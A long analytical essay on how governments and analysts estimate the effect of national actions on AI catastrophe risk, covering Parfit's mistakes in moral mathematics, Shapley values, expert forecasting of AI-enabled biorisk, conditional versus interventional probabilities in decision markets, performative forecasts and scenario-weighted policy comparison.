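
The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) studied these problems in *Reasons and Persons* as questions about what people ought to do. He lists five mistakes in "moral mathematics", and most have a counterpart in estimates of national leverage.

The First Mistake is to judge an act by the actor's share of the total benefit. A government makes it when it uses its Shapley value to decide whether to join an agreement. In Parfit's example, four people are enough to save a hundred trapped miners, and five are available. If all five go, each one's share is twenty lives. One of them could save ten other people instead. If that person compared shares, they would go to the mine, and the ten would die even though the other four could have saved all the miners. If there are only four rescuers and one could save fifty people elsewhere, that rescuer's share at the mine is 25, so comparing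 shares would lead them to leave. Fifty people would be saved, but a hundred miners would die. Parfit thinks each of the four can correctly claim to have saved a hundred people with the others' help. These claims all describe the same rescue, so they shouldn't be added up to 400.

Concluding that neither of two countries did anything because each one's effect was zero is an example of what Parfit calls the Second Mistake, considering only the effects of a single act. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, neither made a difference, but Parfit says both acted wrongly because together they killed him. Sempere applies the same reasoning to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In the example, ten people each publish a copy, and the first copy is enough to cause all the damage, 10 million units. Each person's counterfactual damage is zero, but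 each one's Shapley share is 1 million. Parfit's principle explains why all ten are to blame, and the Shapley value is one way to divide the blame among them.

A country may have a moral reason not to help cause a harm that others would cause anyway. But unless its refusal influenced someone else, the refusal would not reduce the risk, and an estimate of the country's leverage should be zero.

Parfit also limits the group to the smallest one whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. This excludes bystanders, which partly answers the worry about choosing the list of players. But when five countries join an agreement that needs four, any two of them could have made it fail by staying out. Each of the ten possible pairs is therefore a smallest group, and the rule gives no way to choose between them.

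The Third Mistake is to ignore small chances when the stakes are very large. A government makes this mistake if it treats a low chance of being pivotal as zero. If each of the other four countries has a 10% chance of joining, the chance that exactly three join is 0.36%. With V at 2 percentage points, joining lowers the risk by 0.0072 points. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, joining prevents 72 deaths in expectation. That may justify a cheap signature, though perhaps not an expensive export ban.

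The Fourth and Fifth Mistakes are to dismiss effects that are tiny or imperceptible for each person but affect a great many people. An analyst makes the Fourth Mistake by calling a small reduction in a worldwide risk negligible without multiplying it by the number of people at risk.

### Which number to use

A government deciding whether to act should estimate the expected counterfactual effect, which is V multiplied by the change in the probability of success that the country's action would cause. The estimate should include the country's influence on others, and the government should compare it with the best other use of the same money and diplomatic effort. Parfit adds that people should ask whether they belong to a group that could do better by acting differently, and whether they could persuade it to do so. For a government, that may mean evaluating a proposal to change the agreement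 as a separate action.

The Shapley value is a reasonable starting point for deciding who should get credit or pay, provided the analyst names the players. Simple counterfactuals can't set the payments. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham explain in their course slides *The Shapley Value* that when a group needs every member, each member's contribution is the whole value, so there isn't enough to pay everyone that much. Governments may still want to adjust the shares for wealth, which the formula ignores.

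A funder comparing countries needs to use the same measure for all of them. Sempere points out that when saving a life requires all of four parties, a donor's cost per life is four times as high by the Shapley value as by the simple counterfactual. A country that reported its Shapley value would therefore look worse than an equally useful one that reported its counterfactual effect.

The table gives four estimates for the agreement that needs four of five countries, again with V at 2 points.

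| Measure | One member's effect (points) | Sum over members (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, if exactly four joined | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Counterfactual, if all five joined | 0 | 0 |
| Expected effect before anyone decides, p = 0.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| Shapley value, if all five joined | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Only the Shapley values add up to what the agreement achieves. A report on one country should therefore state which measure it uses, what it assumes about the other countries, how many of them the agreement needs, and the joint effect V. Readers can then calculate the expected effect of the whole agreement by multiplying V by the probability that at least four countries join. With p = 0.9, that probability is 92%, so the agreement is expected to lower the risk by about 1.8 points. That figure should be counted only once, however many national reports discuss it.

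## Getting probabilities from experts and markets

The calculations so far need probabilities that nobody can look up. No AI catastrophe on the scale discussed here has happened, so there is no record of how often one follows a given law. Analysts therefore ask experts for estimates or infer them from prediction markets. Both methods can produce useful numbers, but the numbers tend to measure something slightly different from what a government needs to know, and the difference can make a helpful policy look harmful.

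### Asking several people

Structured elicitation collects probabilities from a group without letting its most senior or talkative member decide the answer. The organiser asks a question that can be settled later, such as "Will a human-caused epidemic kill more than 100,000 people in 2028?", and specifies whether a laboratory accident counts. Each person privately gives one probability with the policy and one without it, and writes down their reasons. The group then reads and discusses the answers, everyone revises their own in private, and the organiser combines the results.

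How the organiser combines experts' estimates matters a lot for rare events. Suppose five experts put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5% (invented figures). The median is 0.3%, and the mean is 1.28%, over four times as high, because it depends mostly on the 5% estimate. The geometric mean of the odds gives 0.28%. The median protects the result against a careless answer, but it also discards anything the fifth expert may have noticed that the others missed. The organiser can easily publish all five answers so that readers can choose how to combine them.

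Medians can also misstate the effect of a policy. Suppose one expert thinks a law would leave the risk at 2%, another thinks it would leave the risk at 6%, and a third thinks it would cut the risk from 5% to 1%. The median is 5% without the law and 2% with it, an apparent reduction of 3 percentage points, even though two of the three experts think the law would not change the risk. The organiser should first calculate the difference for each expert, then combine those differences.

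### The 2025 study of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) is, by its organisers' account, the largest study of expert opinion on how AI might help people make biological weapons. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments to estimate the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then repeated the estimate under thirteen assumptions about the abilities of large language models, the AI models behind chatbots, and under further assumptions about safeguards.

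| Assumption | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards on models require developers to keep model weights private and block jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. The other safeguard is a legal requirement in major economies that companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA check their customers and orders. Together, the measures lower the median by 0.85 percentage points, which undoes about nine-tenths of the increase from AI. Since each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, this reduction would save at least 850 lives a year in expectation.

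The 0.85-point reduction combines screening with safeguards on models and assumes screening in all the major economies, so a government considering its own screening law can't attribute the whole reduction to that law. If one country screened alone, a terrorist could order from a company abroad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that screening everywhere accounts for 0.4 of the 0.85 points, that half of would-be attackers would have ordered from the country in question, and that 70% of those it turned away would succeed abroad. The country's law would then account for 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06 points, about a fourteenth of the published reduction.

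Later evidence casts some doubt on the study's conditional forecasts. Most respondents expected AI not to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Anyone who stood by both of their answers should then have raised their forecast from around 0.3% towards 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues later questioned 77 people for the same institute in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader outcome that included epidemics causing $1 trillion in damage. These were different respondents, who may have given the test less weight. People may also overestimate how much a hypothetical piece of news would change their minds.

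### How far the respondents disagree

Estimates varied widely around the median of 0.3%. In the later survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more. A law that halved the risk would therefore look at least 200 times as valuable to the second group as to the first.

Probability estimates also depend on the kind of expert. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives two median estimates of the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of the world's people by 2050: 1.5% from superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and 8% from specialists in the subject.

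A randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site gives a little evidence about which forecasters to believe. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus, and the 77 people in the later survey predicted the result. The median forecaster expected 12% of the novices with only the internet to complete the three main tasks, and 27% of those who also had AI. In fact, 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the AI group did so, a difference small enough to be chance. Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, expecting 40% in the AI group. But this was one trial, the gap between the groups of forecasters could also be chance, and the novices used models from mid-2025, which are well behind today's.

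Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together, which Parry and colleagues describe as greater consensus. But because the forecasters saw the results and each other's forecasts at the same time, some of them may simply have moved towards the group's view.

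Analysts can check a survey estimate by building their own from its parts, as in the earlier chain of factors. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* builds its estimate from historical cases, expert estimates and comparisons with similar events. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if a study of how attackers would operate also gave worrying results. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians, but their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had given their numbers before reading it.

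### Why did the policy pass?

Even a perfectly informed expert's answer to "How likely is a catastrophe if the government passes this law?" can be misleading about the law's effect. Alarming incidents often prompt laws, so a careful expert who imagines the law passing will infer that something probably went wrong and raise the estimate.

In an invented example, an alarming AI incident has a 30% chance of happening. The government has an 80% chance of adopting the policy after an incident and a 10% chance otherwise. The policy lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15% if there has been an incident, and from 6% to 4% if there hasn't.

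| What happens | Probability | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Incident, policy | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 15% |
| Incident, no policy | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 20% |
| No incident, policy | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 4% |
| No incident, no policy | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 6% |

The policy passes with a total probability of 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31. Someone who learns only that it passed, or that it did not, should expect these risks:

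P(R | a) = (0.24 × 15% + 0.07 × 4%) / 0.31 = 12.5%

P(R | a₀) = (0.06 × 20% + 0.63 × 6%) / 0.69 = 7.2%

These conditional probabilities make the policy look as if it adds 5.3 points of risk. But they mostly compare futures that have had an incident with futures that haven't, since an incident has happened in 77% of the futures with the policy (0.24 / 0.31) and only 9% of those without it (0.06 / 0.69).

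A government deciding whether to adopt the policy needs interventional probabilities. Its choice can't change whether the incident happens, so the incident keeps its probability of 0.3 in both futures:

P(R | do(a)) = 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 4% = 7.3%

P(R | do(a₀)) = 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 6% = 10.2%

The policy lowers the risk by 2.9 points. Both pairs of numbers come from the same beliefs, and each is correct for a different question.

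The error can also make a policy look more effective than it is. If careful governments are the ones that pass AI laws, and they would also have prevented disasters in other ways, the conditional probabilities will reflect their general caution as well as the effect of the law.

Respondents in the 2025 study had to assume a fixed level of AI ability when they considered the safeguards, which removes one important confounder but leaves others. Told that every major economy screens DNA orders, respondents might infer that this world has had a frightening near miss, or that its governments cooperate better than ours do. The first inference would make the safeguards look less useful and the second more useful, and we can't tell from the medians which was stronger. The rise to 1.5% is ambiguous in the same way, because AI that beats virologists on a test probably has other new abilities too.

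Conditional probabilities are the right ones to use when the condition is only evidence about the outcome. Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial in 2026 found 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without it, and their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A trial result doesn't cause an epidemic, but it is evidence of how dangerous AI has become, which is what the institute wanted to measure.

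### Conditional markets

A prediction market turns bets into a probability. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and trades at 30 cents, traders treat the event as about 30% likely. In a conditional market, the operator refunds every trade if a specified condition is not met. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which a government would choose between policies by comparing the prices conditional on each one.

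Such a market has the same problem. In the example above, a contract on a catastrophe that counts only if the policy passes should sell for 12.5 cents, and one that counts only if the policy fails should sell for 7.2 cents. Traders who priced the first contract at 7.3 cents, the interventional probability, would lose money to traders who accounted for why policies pass. Smarter traders or a larger market would bring prices closer to the conditional probabilities, but comparing those doesn't measure the policy's effect.

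Anders, who started a discussion of the problem on the forum LessWrong in 2015, used an example in which the result of the American election has no effect on the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States. There are seven equally likely states of the world. North Korea's leader is still in power in four of them and has fallen in three. The chance of an attack is one half if he is in power and zero if he is not. Hillary Clinton wins in two of the four states where he is in power and one of the three where he has fallen, while Jeb Bush wins in two of each. The probability of an attack is therefore one in three given a Clinton victory and one in four given a Bush victory. Voters who compared the market prices would choose Bush, even though their choice would not change the risk. Anders had believed that refunding trades solved the problem, until somebody at a meeting pointed out that it doesn't.

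One reply is to wait for the final prices. If everybody knows before trading ends whether the incident has happened, those prices will be 15 and 20 cents after an incident, or 4 and 6 cents without one. Either pair shows that the policy helps. Anders accepts that the bias should shrink as the decision approaches.

It may not disappear, though, if the incident is secret. Suppose the incident is a near miss at a laboratory that ministers know about from a classified report. Prices would stay at 12.5 and 7.2 cents until the government announced its decision, because the decision would be traders' only evidence about the incident. Such secrets are common in security policy. An election can have the same effect, since the voters who turn out to support a referendum may also elect a particular president, and nobody knows who has turned out until the exit polls.

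### Letting the market decide

Another reply is that the government should promise to follow the market prices alone. If it keeps that promise, an incident or a minister's secret can affect the decision only through those prices. The promise would have to be credible, and Anders notes that a government could make it for only one market per decision.

This removes one bias but introduces another, because each trade now counts only if the market selects that option. Suppose the government will choose whichever of two bills has the lower market price for a catastrophe. Everyone agrees that the risk is 9% under bill A and equally likely to be 4% or 16% under bill B. Researchers will find out which before trading ends. If they find that it is 16%, the government will choose A and the operator will refund trades on B. A contract on B bought today will therefore count only if the risk is 4%, so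 its price should be 4 cents, even though B's average risk is 10%.

The government still makes the right choice here, because it acts on the final price, which includes the researchers' finding. That is a fair defence of decision markets, but it is less help to an analyst who reads B's price halfway through and reports that bill B would reduce the risk to 4%. The losing bill's price may never become accurate, because traders have little reason to correct it when the operator will refund their trades.

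Traders may even have a reason to mislead. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) explains that always choosing the option with the best forecast does not reliably reward honesty. Suppose the market correctly puts the risk under bill A at 9% and puts the risk under bill B at 20%, but the last trader knows that B's true figure is 10%. Traders are paid for reducing the forecast's squared error. If the trader moves B to 10%, the government chooses A and the trader earns nothing. If the trader moves B to 8%, the government chooses B, the worse bill, and the trader can expect a reward of 0.0096 because the squared error has fallen from 0.01 to 0.0004.

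### Deciding by lottery

The remedy is to give every option some chance of selection and to make the payoffs larger when an unlikely option wins. If the government selects bill B with probability φ, the market multiplies B's payoffs by 1/φ. The trader's expected reward for a forecast about B is then

φ × (1/φ) × improvement in accuracy = improvement in accuracy

so it no longer depends on which bill the government chooses. In the last example, honesty would earn 0.01 on average and the false 8% would earn 0.0096. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that this scaling also works when people trade ordinary contracts, as they would on a stock exchange. The government can still favour the better option heavily, as long as no option has a probability of zero. A lottery deals with the first trap too. If it settled the policy in the earlier example without regard to the incident, the prices would be 7.3 and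 10.2 cents.

The lottery sometimes forces the government to do what it thinks is wrong. Suppose the government adopts the policy with probability 95% and lets the lottery reject it the other 5% of the time. The policy lowers the risk by 2.9 percentage points, so the lottery adds 0.05 × 2.9 = 0.145 percentage points to the risk on average. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, that is 1,450 expected deaths in exchange for a more honest forecast. A smaller chance of rejection means fewer expected deaths but more extreme payoffs. At 1%, a contract that would normally pay $1 has to pay $100, and somebody must hold the money to cover it.

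A government would probably not let a random draw decide whether to pass a safety law. If traders expect it to ignore an unwelcome draw, they have no reason to forecast honestly for that option. Anders also points out that most such political questions concern a single event in a whole country, so there is little room for a trial. Lotteries are more realistic for smaller choices, such as which companies a regulator inspects first, and the results could improve the estimate of one factor in the causal chain.

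Catastrophe markets have another weakness that a lottery would not fix. According to one reply to Anders, $100 is worth less in a country that has suffered a nuclear attack. Traders will therefore pay too little for contracts that pay out only after a disaster. A contract on a catastrophe by 2040 could also tie up their money for more than a decade.

### Forecasts that change the decision

A published forecast may itself lead a government to act, which can make the forecast wrong. Suppose a government will pass a law if a respected institute puts the risk of an AI catastrophe above 8%, and the risk is 10% without the law and 7% with it (invented figures). If the institute publishes 10%, the law passes and the risk falls to 7%. If it publishes 7%, the law fails and the risk stays at 10%. Any other single figure would also be wrong, because the risk can only end up at 7% or 10%.

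*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies forecasts of this kind, which it calls performative. Its example is a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that prompts social distancing and so prevents the rise. The solution is to publish a forecast for each possible decision. The institute would say 10% without the law and 7% with it, and both figures would stay correct whatever the government did next.

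This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the decision, and nothing else influences both the decision and the outcome. The second condition rules out the earlier trap. The first could fail if a figure of 10% frightened AI companies into taking precautions even without a law. The institute would then have to include the companies' reaction among the decisions it forecasts for.

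A pair of correct forecasts may exist without the forecaster having any reason to publish it. Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules cannot guarantee such a reason, even when both conditions hold. One cause is that some futures are easier to predict than others. Suppose a law would cut a risk from 50% to 1%. An honest forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.25 without the law and about 0.01 with it. The forecaster therefore scores better if the law passes, and may exaggerate the danger to get it passed.

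Boeken and colleagues propose two fixes. The first ties the forecaster's reward partly to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, so that both want the same decision. The second scores only the gap between the forecast and the true probability, excluding error due to chance. For a yes-or-no event, estimating that gap without bias takes at least two independent observations of the same situation. A government deciding once about a catastrophe has at most one, unlike a weather service, which has many.

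### Wording the question

Most organisers can't run a lottery, but they can ask respondents to imagine one. If they ask, "If Britain passes the AI bill in 2027, how likely is a catastrophe before 2040?", respondents may base their answers partly on why they think the bill passed. A better version is "Suppose the vote on the bill is tied and the Speaker settles it by tossing a coin. How likely is a catastrophe before 2040 if the coin passes the bill, and how likely if it rejects the bill?" An evenly split Parliament is probably somewhat worried about AI, but this applies equally to both answers, so it doesn't distort the difference between them much.

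The organiser can instead ask about the confounders directly. Respondents would give the probability of an alarming incident before the vote, then estimate the risk with and without the bill, both if the incident happens and if it doesn't. The organiser would combine these answers as in the worked example. This takes four risk estimates for one yes-or-no circumstance and sixteen for three. Anders raises the same difficulty about markets, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of confounders. Respondents will probably tolerate only two or three circumstances, so the organiser should choose the ones most likely to affect both the government's decision and the risk.

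A question should hold fixed only the circumstances that the policy cannot change. Suppose the policy in the worked example also lowered the chance of an incident from 0.3 to 0.2, by making companies report faults earlier. The risk with the policy would then be 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 4% = 6.2%, and the policy's effect would be 4 points. If respondents had to assume a 0.3 chance of an incident either way, their estimates would miss 1.1 of those points. Similarly, asking respondents to "assume that other countries respond as you would expect them to" lets them include any imitation of the British bill, which "assume that no other country acts" would exclude.

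After collecting the two risk estimates, the organiser can check whether the wording worked by asking each person how likely it was, in each future they imagined, that an alarming incident came before the vote. Someone who understood the coin toss will give the same number for both futures. If they say 77% for the future with the bill and 9% for the one without it, they have answered the conditional question, and the organiser can explain the difference and ask again.

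## Comparing actions across several scenarios

Some actions help a lot if AI develops one way and hardly at all if it develops another. Inspecting the few companies with the best models might prevent a catastrophe while those models stay far ahead of the rest, but it would achieve little once anyone could download a model nearly as good. A single estimate of an action's effect is therefore an average over possible futures, and two analysts who agree about what would happen in each future can still disagree about the average because they assign those futures different probabilities.

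To bring that disagreement into the open, an analyst describes several scenarios, estimates the action's effect inside each one, and weights the results by probability:

effect = Σ w(s) × [P(R | do(a₀), s) − P(R | do(a), s)]

Here s is a scenario, w(s) is its probability, and Σ means the sum over all scenarios. Each bracket compares two futures with the same technology, one without the action and one with it.

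### Choosing the uncertainties

A comparison should include the uncertainties that could change which action is better, even if others would change the world more. If a war over Taiwan would double the risk but leave two actions with equal effects, someone choosing between them can ignore the war. An analyst can quickly test an uncertainty by setting it high and then low, holding the rest at central values, and checking how much the difference between the actions changes.

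The analyst has to limit the number of uncertainties, because each yes-or-no uncertainty doubles the number of scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, began with 25 uncertainties about advanced AI and kept nine, which still gives 512 combinations. It kept those that could change major policy decisions and were as causally independent of one another as possible. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. It then discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten groups.

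Discarding combinations can introduce many errors. The centre defines a "clear front-runner" as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and a narrow American lead as one of less than a year over the leading Chinese developer. It assumes that these cannot both be true without an international agreement, which removes 64 of the 512 combinations. But taken literally, both definitions are met if a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone, so the rule removes that future too.

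The centre also left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse matter more for policy. That is a reasonable way to choose warnings, but it produces a biased sample. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose half of the futures with such models involve large-scale misuse, and a law restricting the models would lower the risk by 2 points in that half and by nothing in the other. The average effect is 1 point, but averaging over only the published scenarios would give 2.

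The final set, in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each. In one scenario, "Plateau", progress has levelled off by late 2026. That has not happened, so the scenario deserves less weight now than it might have in April 2025, when the set was last updated.

### Carnegie's four worlds

In an October 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Winter-Levy and his co-authors use two variables to build four scenarios for middle powers. The variables are the speed of AI progress and the "frontier premium", meaning how far the best systems are ahead of cheap ones. They recommend a different strategy for each scenario: "Chokepoint World", "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage".

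In Chokepoint World, where progress is fast and the gap is large, more compute brings dramatic gains, and companies learn to stop competitors from training cheaper models on their outputs. The United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls, and restricts the best systems more tightly as their cyber and military abilities grow. According to the study, the best option for some middle powers may be a supply-chain position they can use to secure continued access, or some other dependence that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. The names "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage" suggest that the advice for those worlds is more about using AI than about what a country can withhold.

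Winter-Levy and his co-authors also look for strategies that work in several scenarios. They claim that finding leverage at chokepoints is valuable in almost every technological future, and most valuable where AI most endangers middle powers' economic and political standing. This would count as evidence about catastrophe only with a further argument linking that standing to catastrophic risk. For most scenarios, they also say only that leverage helps, without estimating how much. A finance minister needs that estimate because the same money might do more good elsewhere.

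Timing is a bigger problem for countries that do not have a chokepoint yet. The study's own example of a bet that paid off is Taiwan's investment in semiconductors, which began in the early 1980s and took decades to give Taiwan its present position. Suppose a finished chokepoint would be worth 3 units to a country in a fast world and 1 unit in a slow one, but the country has a 20% chance of finishing in time in the fast world and 80% in the slow one. The expected values are 0.6 and 0.8. The world in which the chokepoint would be most useful is then the one in which trying to build it is worth less. (The numbers are invented. They don't apply to the Dutch or the Taiwanese, who already hold one.)

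Taiwan's chips and China's electric vehicles are also successes chosen in hindsight. A government judging whether big bets succeed would want to know about the countries that made equally big ones and failed.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five scenarios that range from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody controls. The scenarios combine different assumptions about the pace of progress, how well people can control AI, the number of leading developers and the gap between them. The Centre for International Governance Innovation published the report in 2026, following a March 2025 workshop that it held with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office for about 30 officials, researchers and people from industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose the scenarios to bring out neglected risks, and they ask readers to temporarily set aside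 which futures are most likely.

Their overview pairs each scenario with a possible response, such as better cyber defences if AI progress stalls and international cooperation to prevent an uncontrollable superintelligence. It does not estimate how much any response would help. Five responses in five scenarios make 25 combinations, and the overview covers only five. The other 20 matter because a government has to act before it knows which scenario it is in. It would want to know, for instance, how much it would lose from a treaty on superintelligence if progress stalled, and whether cyber defences would help if progress continued.

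### One table, several answers

The table below uses Carnegie's two variables and invented figures to show by how many percentage points two actions, A and B, would each reduce risk. A could be a measure aimed at one kind of danger, and B a modest general protection.

| World | Risk with neither action | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, large gap | 20% | 3 | 1 |
| Fast progress, small gap | 12% | 0 | 1 |
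| Slow progress, large gap | 4% | 0 | 1 |
| Slow progress, small gap | 5% | 1 | 1 |

Each effect must be measured against the baseline in its own row. With equal weights, the average risk with neither action is 10.25%. Using that average as the baseline everywhere would make action A appear to raise the risk by almost 7 points in the first world, where 17% remains after A.

If the four worlds are equally likely, A and B each lower the risk by an average of 1.0 point. If the first has a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, A lowers it by 1.4 points and B still lowers it by 1.0. An analyst who wants to prevent as many catastrophes as possible, and who can defend the weights, should go by this average. Equal weights are also a forecast, which here gives the most dangerous world a probability of 0.25, although people often choose them because they seem neutral.

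Someone who distrusts all the weights might choose the action with the better worst case. That action is B, which always achieves at least 1 point, while A may achieve nothing. Because this rule doesn't depend on probability, they would still choose B if the second and third worlds had a combined chance of one in a million, even though A would then almost certainly do at least as well as B.

The worst-case rule above compares actions by their smallest reduction in risk, but a government might care more about the largest risk that remains. That is 17% with A and 19% with B, so A has the better worst case by this standard. Both standards are called the worst-case rule, so a report that uses one should specify which.

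An action's regret is how much better the best available action would have done in the world that turns out to be real. A's largest regret is 1 point, in the second and third worlds, and B's is 2 points, in the first. A minister who expects an inquiry after a disaster may find minimising the largest regret attractive, and the rule needs no probabilities. But it has an odd weakness, which is that adding an action nobody intends to choose can change which action it selects. Suppose an adviser adds an action C with effects of 0, 3, 0 and 0, which average only 0.75 with equal weights. A's largest regret rises to 3 points, because C would have done so well in the second world, while B's stays at 2. The rule now selects B instead of A, although the effects of both are the same as before.

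### When the variables move together

Winter-Levy and his co-authors admit that their two variables are not fully independent, since progress that relies on huge amounts of compute may be both rapid and hard for others to copy. They treat this as a minor qualification, which it is for a chart that shows the range of possibilities. But when an analyst weights the scenarios by probability, the dependence between the variables can determine which action comes out best.

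Suppose fast progress and a large gap each have a 50% chance. If they are independent, each of the four worlds has a 25% chance and the two actions tie. The table shows two cases in which they are not independent. In the first, a large gap is 80% likely under fast progress and 20% likely under slow progress. In the second, those figures are reversed, perhaps because fast progress comes from ideas that leak easily.

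| How the variables are related | Weights, in the order of the worlds above | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fast progress widens the gap | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Fast progress narrows the gap | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

A's effect varies fourfold even though the separate probabilities of fast progress and a large gap stay the same. Analysts should therefore ask experts how likely each of the four combinations is, or ask how likely a large gap would be if progress were fast and then if it were slow.

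In the study, the world may also move from one quadrant to another. If the outcome is a catastrophe before 2040, for example, the period is more than a decade, during which a large gap could open and close again. The scenario then has to describe a sequence of changes with dates, and an action that takes five years to prepare might be ready only after the conditions it suits have passed.

The action may also change which scenario occurs. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that policymakers' decisions can do this at least on the margins, for example when Washington makes catching up harder or easier by changing its export controls. The weighted formula above leaves this out because it uses the same weights with and without the action.

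Suppose the United States takes action B, and the action includes computing subsidies that speed up progress. It still lowers the risk by 1 percentage point within every world, but it also moves 10 percentage points of probability from the slow world with a large gap to the fast one. The total risk rises from 10.25% to 10.85%. An action can therefore lower the risk in every scenario and still raise it overall. For most middle powers, the shift in probability will be close to zero and the simpler formula is enough, but an estimate for the United States or China should include the shift.

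### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method for making decisions when people cannot agree on the probabilities. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes call for testing a proposed action in a very large number of simulated futures instead of a handful. The analyst looks for common features of the futures where the action fails, changes the action to address them, and runs the simulation again. The analyst considers probabilities only at the end, by asking how likely those bad futures would have to be for another action to be the better choice.

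In the small table above, for example, A beats B whenever the first world is more likely than the average of the second and third. If the second and third each have a probability of 20%, someone who puts the first at 25% and someone who puts it at 50% should both choose A, so they don't need to agree on the number. A and B have equal effects in the fourth world, so its probability is needed only to make the total 100%.

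The next step is to look for a better action. If effects scale with spending, a government could put two-thirds of its money into A and a third into B. The reductions would be 2.33, 0.33, 0.33 and 1 point, and the largest regret would be 0.67, lower than for either action alone. This method works for budgets but not for all-or-nothing actions such as signing a treaty.

A government could also wait, and the Carnegie study recommends keeping options open and gathering information where the right choice isn't clear. If the scenarios are weighted equally, a government that knew which one it was in before choosing would achieve 1.5 points on average, half a point more than it can achieve now. But if the delay reduced the effect by a third, waiting would be no better than acting now. The study also warns that countries that wait for total clarity may act too late.

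Robust decision making has its critics. McPhail and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, discuss how different definitions of a robust choice can rank the same options differently, as the rules for A and B do here. Calling an action robust therefore still involves a judgement about values. Bayesians, who think people should express all their uncertainty as probabilities, object that the method uses probabilities without stating them. An analyst who simulates 1,000 futures has to decide how fast and how slow progress could be. If the range includes very slow progress, 900 of the futures may be slow, and an action that fails only under fast progress will seem to fail rarely. The method's defenders reply that the simulations are for finding weaknesses, and that nobody should read the share of failures as a probability. That reply is fair if the people who receive the report also know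 not to read the share that way.

The method is also hard to apply to AI in practice. RAND has used it to study water supplies on the Colorado River, where planners have long records of flow and tested models of the reservoirs. Models of AI risk so far depend on quantities that nobody has measured, such as the productivity of safety research. Running one of them 10,000 times explores its assumptions thoroughly but reveals little about futures that its equations exclude. The evidence may support no more than a table with four rows and a search for the weights at which the best action changes.

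### Why detailed scenarios feel likely

People are bad at judging how likely a scenario is. Each added detail makes it less probable, because one more thing has to be true, but can also make it easier to believe. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested two groups at a conference of forecasters, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports average estimates of 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion. The combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, but it seemed more likely because the invasion gave a reason for the suspension.

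Splitting a category into a list can also raise its estimated probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes averaged 22%, 18% and 33%, a total of 73% for the same set of causes. Estimates of AI misuse will probably add up to a higher total if a report splits misuse into attacks by terrorists, criminals and hostile states than if it treats misuse as one category.

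Splitting a scenario distorts the comparison even more when the analyst then weights all scenarios equally. Dividing the first world in the table into three variants and leaving the others whole gives that world three of six equal shares, or half the probability. That choice alone raises A's average effect from 1.0 to 1.67 points.

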